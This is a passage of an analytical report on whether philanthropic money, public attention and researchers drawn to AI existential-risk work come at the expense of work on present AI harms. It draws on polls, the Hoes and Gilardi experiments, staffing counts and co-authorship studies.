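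Some present-harms groups may not want the money, because a group that campaigns against AI companies could lose credibility if it depended on gifts from their shareholders. The existential-risk side has the same worry, and the Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. If present-harms groups refuse too, *q* for these donors falls, because the groups don't lose money they would have turned down. TNW points out that accepting the money also carries a risk, since a fall in AI companies' share prices would cut the budgets of the organisations that scrutinise them, perhaps just when a failure had shown why scrutiny was necessary.

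The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a donor that has to choose between existential risk and present AI harms. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW, and Manifund lists its priorities as curing diseases, "AI resilience", and civil society and philanthropy. It is also developing a programme on AI's economic effects. The resilience budget covers both model safety and work on chatbots and teenagers, so an extra $10 million for the first could easily come from the second. Coefficient Giving never had to make that choice because it had no programme for present harms.

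How much present-harms groups gain or lose will depend on how new donors divide their money. If $37 billion a year became available and a tenth went to catastrophic risks, a displacement rate of 5% would cost present-harms work $185 million a year, nearly twice what Humanity AI now promises. If 1% of the $37 billion went to present harms, those groups would receive $370 million a year. Both could happen, leaving the groups with far more money than they have today but a third less than they would have received without the competition.

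## Public concern and media attention

Critics of AI safety say it draws attention as well as money away from present harms, and pollsters ask about AI often enough to test part of this claim. In most surveys that cover both, Americans worry more about lost jobs, misinformation and privacy than about extinction. Experiments also suggest that reading about extinction reduces worry about present harms little, if at all. There is much less evidence on whether editors, foundation boards and officials have shifted their attention, which could happen even if public worry stayed the same.

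### How Americans rank AI's dangers

In the largest survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over for the AI company Anthropic in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Job loss came first at 64%, while 56% worried about "cognitive dependency", or people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

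Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people fear about AI, but YouGov found a similar order of concerns in its own survey in early 2026, which asked about technology in general. Misinformation concerned 84% of Americans, personal privacy 83% and government surveillance 76%, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. People also raise everyday worries when they aren't given a list to choose from. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, voters described their concerns in their own words, and misinformation and the decline of human skills were two of the three main themes.

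Many of these worries, however, are about the future. In June 2026, 71% of 3,488 adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). But in a March poll, only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Worries about cognitive dependency are also mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of the people who told Anthropic they had this worry would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow.

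The public therefore ranks familiar harms above extinction, which is slightly different from ranking present harms above future ones. Discrimination, a central subject of AI ethics, is not among the five worries that Anthropic describes as the most common. Loss of privacy is the present harm that worries the most people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July. Over the next ten years, 69% expected AI to damage personal privacy and data security, compared with 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs. The survey had no question about extinction. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for privacy, with 71% of the 5,119 adults they surveyed in February saying that wider use of AI would make their personal information less secure.

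### The wording of the question

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on how pollsters ask. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. A year earlier, YouGov (2025) found that 43% of 1,112 adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

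Timing probably explains part of the difference, since Quinnipiac published its poll after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. The questions also differ, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can reasonably be very concerned about it without thinking it likely.

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous AI agents. This doesn't clearly show greater concern about present harms, because the first answer also covers risks that catastrophic-risk funders worry about, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

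Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, but they didn't rate every goal this highly, since only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

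In the last of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments, from 2024, participants thought immediate AI harms such as bias were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened. The similar severity ratings seem strange, since an existential harm could kill everyone. The ten-point scale may explain them, because someone who has already given job losses a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

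| What the question measured | Source | Extinction or loss of control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal worry | Anthropic and The Decoder, late 2025 | 27% | Job loss 64%, misinformation 52% |
| Concern about technology in general | YouGov, early 2026 | 41% | Misinformation 84%, privacy 83% |
| The greater of two concerns | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Autonomous AI agents 33% | People using AI to do harm 52% |
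| Importance for government | Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | Human control of AI, about 80% | Protecting workers, about 80% |
| Likelihood | Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Lower | Higher |
| Impact if it happened | Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | About equal | About equal |

Specialists' answers also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. Some of this gap may exist because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. They disagreed a good deal, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of their top threes.

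### AI among other political issues

All these rankings compare one AI risk with another, but AI as a whole is a low priority for most voters. In the poll that Jain reports, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. While 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, a quarter of all voters thought so and still left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. Allowing for rounding, that is about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Expecting extinction from AI seems to have almost no effect on whether people treat AI as a political priority.

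Jain's poll predates the summer's news about rogue agents, but the order of voters' concerns had not changed much by the midterm elections in November. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in Gallup's polling.

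Because AI is a low priority, attention to extinction risk could displace many topics other than present AI harms. When a newspaper gives an extra page to rogue AI, the page may come from housing or foreign policy, which take up far more space than biased algorithms do. The low priority of AI also means that voters put little pressure on officials to favour either kind of AI risk.

Data centres are an exception. According to EconoTimes, 72% of people in a separate poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between its surveys in February–March and June–July 2026. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the rise. Their general view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. A local grievance about AI apparently spread quickly in a year when warnings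 about losing control of AI were also common.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments to test directly whether talk of extinction changes people's minds about present harms, which polls can't show. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

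Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had taken real headlines and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups.

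Participants then rated the existential risks, immediate risks and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up a harm's likelihood with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood in the next ten years and about impact. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

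The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
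| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi raised it because they were testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance), and some would look significant by chance.

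Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a decrease from the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result that just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The study's title states without qualification that existential risk narratives do not distract, but a critic who had seen only the second experiment could fairly have called it evidence of distraction.

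The third experiment is a better test of impact than the second. It had more participants, and each rated every kind of outcome instead of just one. Its unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But half of the second sample was British and the third had no British participants, so the fall in the second experiment could be due to chance or could be real in Britain.

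These experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about biased software, but they are weaker evidence about attention. Participants could give everything a high rating, whereas someone with ten minutes for the news has to skip some of it. The group that read nothing isn't a perfect comparison either, because a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about hiring software. Reading five headlines in one day also may not have the same effect as two years of warnings from famous scientists. Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the title does, saying in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

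No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treats them as evidence against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For the opposing argument, that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues.

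### Attention after the spring of 2023

Public discussion of extinction risk from AI surged in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. If this discussion draws attention away from present harms, there should be some sign of it in the months that followed. In December 2023 a researcher in AI governance, whose work was closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, looked for evidence of this effect in five places.

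President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later better supports the critics' account, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Neither event shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the laws passed since then are a better test.

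Google searches allow a more systematic comparison. Interest in "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" was higher after the surge than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge. But ChatGPT was also increasing interest in AI generally, so the researcher used a statistical model to separate out the effect of interest in existential risk. The model covered 14 search terms, from "copyright" to the names of individual advocates. For ten of them, interest in existential risk had no effect distinguishable from zero. It seemed to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, and to reduce searches for "copyright" and, very slightly, for "AI ethics".

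Search interest rose for two topics and fell for two, which is roughly what one would expect if talk of extinction moved attention around without reducing it overall. However, the model makes the strong assumption that no unmeasured event affected several of these topics at once. A lawsuit by artists against an AI company, or a speech that mentioned both bias and extinction, would violate this assumption. "Copyright" is a poor measure because most people who search for it have no interest in AI.

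The researcher then counted Twitter followers. AI ethics advocates gained them at least as fast during and after the surge as before, and Bender and two others saw sudden jumps. Journalists looking for someone to disagree with Hinton probably helped. But a person can easily follow both Bender and Yudkowsky, so growing audiences on both sides do not rule out competition for scarcer resources.

In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant worth more than six times the roughly $210,000 it gave in 2019. The MacArthur Foundation added $500,000 over two years. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this money before the surge. Like the groups' accounts, these grants rule out a collapse in funding but not a small loss.

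The last comparison was with environmentalism. Campaigners seldom complain that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. That might mean one environmental worry doesn't crowd out another. It might also mean, as the researcher suspected, that nearly everyone who cares about today's environmental damage also cares about climate change, so there is no rival group to complain, as there is with AI. Rich countries took up climate change after they had reduced their air pollution, so it is hard to know whether they would have neglected air pollution if they had worried about both at once.

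The search data end in 2023, before the much larger wave of warnings in 2026, when even the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. YouGov polls provide some later evidence. Between March and June 2025, concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43%, the share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. However, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

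That fall didn't last, or at least other pollsters don't find it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Fears of extinction and of ordinary harm have mostly grown together. They may reinforce each other, or people may be reacting to more capable AI systems. The polls can't show which explanation is right, but they make it hard to argue that the public has forgotten about present harms.

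### Editors, boards and officials

Institutions such as newspapers can shift their attention even when public concern stays the same. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, nine on present harms and one on extinction. After a famous scientist issues a warning, the editor runs five of each. Coverage of present harms has fallen from nine stories to five, yet readers may be as worried about their jobs as before, since they know their jobs firsthand. If the editor instead expands AI coverage to 20 stories and splits it equally, present harms get ten stories, one more than before, though their share has fallen from 90% to 50%. Surveys of readers would not distinguish these two cases. A count of stories over several years would, but nobody seems to have published one that covers both kinds of harm and continues into 2026.

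Some editors have responded to warnings about extinction by writing about AI's present harms. In June 2023, weeks after the statement from the Center for AI Safety, *Nature* argued in an editorial headline that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Price, who criticises the editorial, points out that the *Washington Post* ran a similarly dismissive article a week later. But Hoes and Gilardi, citing research on British headlines, observe that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes.

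The people who run institutions also differ from the public. A foundation's board might have a dozen members who read the same reports and know the same experts. If three of them became convinced that AI could kill everyone, the foundation could change its priorities within a year, and the shift would not show up in a national poll. The Packard Foundation's grants for meetings on AI risk needed the agreement of a few people at the foundation, regardless of public opinion.

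More than twice as many Americans worry about losing jobs to AI as worry about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, but philanthropy as a whole spends about 15 times as much on the rogue-AI risk as on job losses. Defenders of AI safety therefore can't infer from the public's unchanged worry about jobs that donors' attention is unchanged too.

Officials need votes, but most voters rank AI low among political issues, so a minister can hold a summit on extinction risk, or decline to, without much fear of losing an election over it. Public concern therefore only loosely limits how officials divide their time, and requests from companies, experts and campaigners may matter more.

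### Causes without majority support

Alexander Berger thinks philanthropists are right to depart from public opinion. Smith asked whether it bothered him that traditional philanthropists find some of Coefficient Giving's causes, such as shrimp welfare, weird. Berger replied that weirdness was a drawback but that philanthropy is well suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, meaning those with a strong ethical argument behind them that might never win majority support and that no market would pay for. Global health was one of his examples. Bed nets for Malawi will never decide an American election, and the families who need them can't pay much. AI safety was in the same position when the organisation took it up about ten years ago, and Berger recalled that people found the interest baffling.

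Donors can reasonably choose priorities that differ from those in the polls. Majorities have often been wrong about what matters, and a foundation that copied the public's priorities would mostly duplicate what governments already do.

Critics can reply that AI safety has become popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Berger could answer that many people support AI safety but few voters treat AI as a priority, and that governments move too slowly to rely on. He told Smith that philanthropy can pay for technical expertise before a government is ready to regulate, and that regulators may later hire the people philanthropy has trained. But his case for AI safety would then rest on speed and expertise instead of its status as a minority cause.

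Another reply is that the principle equally supports funding work on present harms. A faulty program usually denies benefits to a small group of people, often poor, whom other voters seldom think about. The widow whom Spain's BOSCO software turned down had no more support from a market or a majority of voters than a malaria patient does. If philanthropy exists to help people whom elections overlook, challenging automated decisions should be one of its main concerns. Berger's neglectedness test might still support funding other causes, but applying it requires comparing how much each group already receives.

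The most difficult objection for Berger is that donors who pay for policy research and advocacy are trying to change rules that everyone will have to live under, which gives the public a stronger claim to be consulted. Donors who buy bed nets don't need a majority's permission, because the nets impose almost nothing on anyone else. Ford and MacArthur also pay for efforts to change the law, so they face the same objection, though they have far less money to spend on AI.

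## Researchers and careers

Catastrophic-risk donors could draw people away from present-harms work even if none of their money would otherwise have gone there. Public concern about extinction and bias can grow together, but a researcher cannot do two full-time jobs. Suppose Moskovitz and Tuna pay for five salaries at an AI safety laboratory with money that would otherwise have bought bed nets. If one of the five new employees would otherwise have audited hiring software for bias, present-harms work loses an auditor. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Evidence about who enters AI safety suggests that most technical recruits would otherwise have worked in software or science, and that present-harms work is more likely to lose lawyers and policy specialists.

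### More money than people

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that staff time was the main limit on its impact, and that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient Giving employees on AI grant teams, so $1 billion of commitments this year would be about $23 million each. Coefficient Giving has responded by hiring, shortening its investigations and requiring approval from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant. It also encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for staff.

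When a field has more money than people, part of each extra dollar goes to competing for the same people. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs Tallinn's grant rounds, recently advertised two engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. The $1.1 million a year that Ford and MacArthur were giving Gebru's institute would pay for fewer than four engineers at $300,000. Present-harms groups may lose staff to offers like these, or they may keep them by paying more and employ fewer people. Either could happen even if no donor moved money from present harms to existential risk.

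Training has the opposite effect, because it increases the number of people who can do the work. If a programme teaches a physicist to examine AI models, an auditing group might later hire that physicist. But experienced researchers take years to train, so their supply is close to fixed over a year or two.

### From student group to job

Recruitment often begins at university. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes students comparing career plans at the first general meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism club. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, claims that groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team can "drastically increase" the number of students who enter the field, but that they easily fall apart without strong organisers.

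In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the stereotypes that AI ethics and AI safety hold of each other. People in AI ethics complain that AI safety is better at recruiting college students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and that it helps recruit staff for the companies causing the harms. They also note that some people in AI safety dispute that there is any imbalance of resources.

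A course is usually the next step after a student group. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot Impact course and decided to change careers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, a grant then let her leave her job and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She interned at an AI safety centre in Berkeley and now tests advanced models at the British government's AI Security Institute.

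BlueDot also looks for people who haven't yet thought of applying. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a page for prospective participants, BlueDot's chief executive suggests that participants work out how to win over a "high-value group". The examples are elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads and product managers at fast-growing start-ups, none of which is an obvious source of AI ethics researchers.

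Fellowships are the usual way into research. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, though the article is critical of the field.) Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet together 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish them in 2026.

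Career-change grants have grown even faster. Before 2026, BlueDot had made only 27 grants, worth $12,012. It reported an early total in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, and by 1 November Manifund counted $9.15 million across 1,276 grants. The average grant is about $7,200, but grants for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity generally range from $20,000 to $200,000. According to *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot also offers these recipients introductions and regular advice, and requires a full-time commitment. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career programme to BlueDot, so one organisation now teaches many newcomers and pays for their first months in the field.

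Some fellows will find no job in AI safety. Junior researchers need supervision and experienced ones are scarce, so employers look for people who can work independently from the start. Fellows who are not hired could take their training to an AI ethics group, although an AI company would probably pay them more.

Coefficient Giving supports almost every stage. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of its staff, describes a team that tries to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. The team has funded MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and university groups. The post argues that this work has had large and predictable effects on people now in AI safety, and its author adds in the comments that newcomers often do useful work within a year. The author is assessing the team's own record, but if the assessment is right, philanthropy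 has changed what many people do for a living, which is the first thing a critic would need to show.

### How the community holds together

In the 2024 study *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues examined four settings in which the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true.

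In their account, the four settings reinforce one another. Forecasts that dangerous AI is near make a career in AI safety seem urgent, careers advice leads people into research, and people on the forums discuss that research. Donors pay for much of this activity. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund contributed a large sum, but it closed when his exchange collapsed. The community survived the loss, partly because its members already had jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

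*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography and uses it to warn about monoculture, since a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation may not test its claims properly. The warning concerns the quality of the research more than the supply of researchers. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety grew at the expense of AI ethics. They also weren't writing from a neutral position. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* places the study in a special journal issue on the power of the AI industry, which also includes a paper by Torres.

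### The size of the two fields

The best headcount of the AI safety field dates from September 2025. It estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research, and it lists 70 technical organisations and 45 that work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. A similar estimate for 2022 was 400 people. Over those three years, technical staff doubled and non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500.

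These figures are rough. Their compiler found the organisations with search engines and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from websites. The list gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ten technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at 18. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. AI Now is a present-harms group by most definitions, so anyone using the list to count people drawn away from present harms by AI safety would include some who still work on them.

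No comparable headcount seems to exist for AI ethics, but researchers have counted papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) applied the same method to both fields at 12 conferences and found almost equal numbers of papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also collected nearly equal numbers, but this is weak evidence of the fields' relative sizes because they gathered the two sets differently. Their ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at two conferences, with 937 from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and 833 from the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Their safety papers come from an earlier review and the websites of selected laboratories and researchers.

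| Measure | AI safety | AI ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 2022 | about 400 | no count found | |
| Full-time staff, 2025 | about 1,100 | no count found | |
| Conference papers, 2020–25 (Roytburg and Miller) | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors of those papers | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with at least two of those papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |
| Papers collected to July 2025 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) | 1,780 | 1,770 | |

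The 20,690 authors far outnumber the 1,100 staff because most authors wrote only one of the papers, and many presumably work at universities or companies that the headcount excludes. AI ethics is therefore not a small academic field, regardless of its share of philanthropic funding.

The career choices of a few people could affect work on present harms. AI safety organisations gained about 700 staff between 2022 and 2025. If a tenth of them would otherwise have worked on present harms, that work lost 70 people. This is only 1% of the authors who wrote only on ethics, but it is enough to staff more than four institutes the size of AI Now. The fellowships make the question of diverted talent more pressing, because about twice as many people will finish them in 2026 as worked in the whole AI safety field in 2025.

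### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in whether the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers, kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers.

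They then linked every pair of coauthors, leaving out people with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same field. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If authors had chosen their collaborators without regard to field, about half of the links would have joined people in the same field.

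Mixed authors make up 51% of the people with at least two papers, so it is hard to see how four-fifths of collaborations could be between specialists in one field. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that has only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field. Either choice would make the fields look more separate than they are. However, a single stray keyword could make a specialist count as mixed.

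Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of these chains. They infer that contact between the fields depends on this small group and would break down without it.

Their comparisons weaken that conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share for the remaining top 1% fell to zero in both the real and shuffled networks. Most of the fragility therefore comes from a few people writing a great many papers, as happens in many sciences, and little comes from the divide between safety and ethics.

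A simpler measure gives better evidence that safety and ethics researchers are separated. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but moderate, and co-authorship does not capture other kinds of contact, such as reading and citing each other's work.

### Different recruits or early sorting

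A defender of AI safety would expect this kind of separation if the fields attract different people. A mathematician who spent her teens reading about superintelligence might never have considered studying discrimination in welfare systems. If AI safety had no donors, she would probably work in finance or at a technology company.

The same pattern would appear if early funding had sorted people who could have worked in either field. Ahmed and colleagues open their study with an imagined computer science student interested in the ethical consequences of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading about how to make them safe. If a group concerned with algorithmic bias had provided the free pizza that first term, the student might have become an auditor. Instead, ten years later, the student's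 co-authors would all be in AI safety, and their network would look exactly like the mathematician's.

Roytburg and Miller's data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The papers in their dataset start in 2020, five years after Open Philanthropy began its work on AI safety, so the data don't cover the field before that funding began. The large number of mixed authors suggests that many researchers have the skills for both kinds of work, which means sorting could have happened but doesn't show that it did.

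Some evidence suggests that AI safety money changes what academics study. Transformer reports complaints from specialists in language processing about an influx of trainees in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Two of these specialists, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed grant recipients. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the subject's popularity partly to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. However, the researchers who took up interpretability moved within technical AI research and may never have considered AI ethics, so their choices are better evidence that donors set research agendas than that they displace work on present harms.

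### Problems common to both fields

A researcher who joins one field can still contribute to the other when both study the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems in the titles and abstracts of the 3,550 papers they reviewed. They used software to find words and topics that tended to occur together, then manually classified the risks and remedies the papers discussed. Ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and harms that had already occurred, while safety papers dealt mostly with risks that more capable systems might bring. But researchers in both fields were concerned about opaque AI systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

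Opacity is the clearest example of a shared problem. A method that shows which features of a loan application caused a model to reject it would help the applicant challenge the decision. The same method might help a safety researcher find out whether a model was hiding its aims. Roytburg and Miller also recommend using interpretability tools to audit for bias. A donor who funds such work out of fear of extinction could therefore help present-harms groups, provided that someone adapts the tools for them.

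Overlap in abstracts may exaggerate how much the work has in common. Two papers can both call for transparency when one is about getting a company to publish its training data and the other is about reading a model's internal calculations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some disagreements can't be resolved, and leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to work out how to bring the communities together. They also warn that hostility between the camps may alienate newcomers, in which case both fields would lose people to employers outside AI safety and AI ethics.

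Some catastrophic-risk money already goes to bringing the fields of AI safety and AI ethics together. Manifund's bulletin lists a $1.95 million grant from the Future of Life Institute to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference is one of the few to invite both groups. Roytburg and Miller wrote their paper for that association, and they complain that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

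### What entrants would otherwise have done

There is little direct evidence on entrants' other options. Coefficient Giving's career programme profiles four past recipients. Besides Souly, they are the co-founder of a biology software company, a chemical engineer who had been working to earn money to donate, and Cecil Abungu, a lawyer who specialised in constitutional law. Three of the four came from technical jobs with no obvious link to AI ethics. Abungu is the most likely to have worked on present harms otherwise, because constitutional lawyers can challenge governments over automated decisions. The programme also lists nine kinds of applicant it would consider, including a physicist, a management consultant and a former engineer at an AI company, and none of them comes from AI ethics. But a funder chooses its examples to attract applicants, and four people are too few to represent a field.

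The profiles also suggest that a grant may only speed up a decision its recipient has already made. Bryce Cai, the software founder, estimated that the move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the money. Abungu would probably have taken other work to pay for a doctorate. If these cases are typical, the student groups and courses that first persuade people influence careers more than the later grants do, despite costing much less per person.

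MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but this doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. A survey could ask all entrants what job they would have taken instead, though people are poor judges of this. It would be better to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. There are thousands of them, because so many fellowships reject more than 97% of applicants. If many of them now worked in AI ethics, but few of those who narrowly got in did, that would be strong evidence of displacement. No such comparison appears to have been published.

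A reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Such a move might misallocate talent, but it would hurt the homeless rather than groups working on present AI harms.

AI companies compete for people with technical skills much more strongly than philanthropy does. Transformer puts the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science at about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, nearly three times as many people as the whole AI safety field had that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job advertisements for AI developers between 2010 and early 2026. A machine learning graduate who wants to study bias gives up a large salary to do so,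 whether or not AI safety grants exist. These salaries also draw people away from AI safety charities, and some of those people take safety jobs at the companies.

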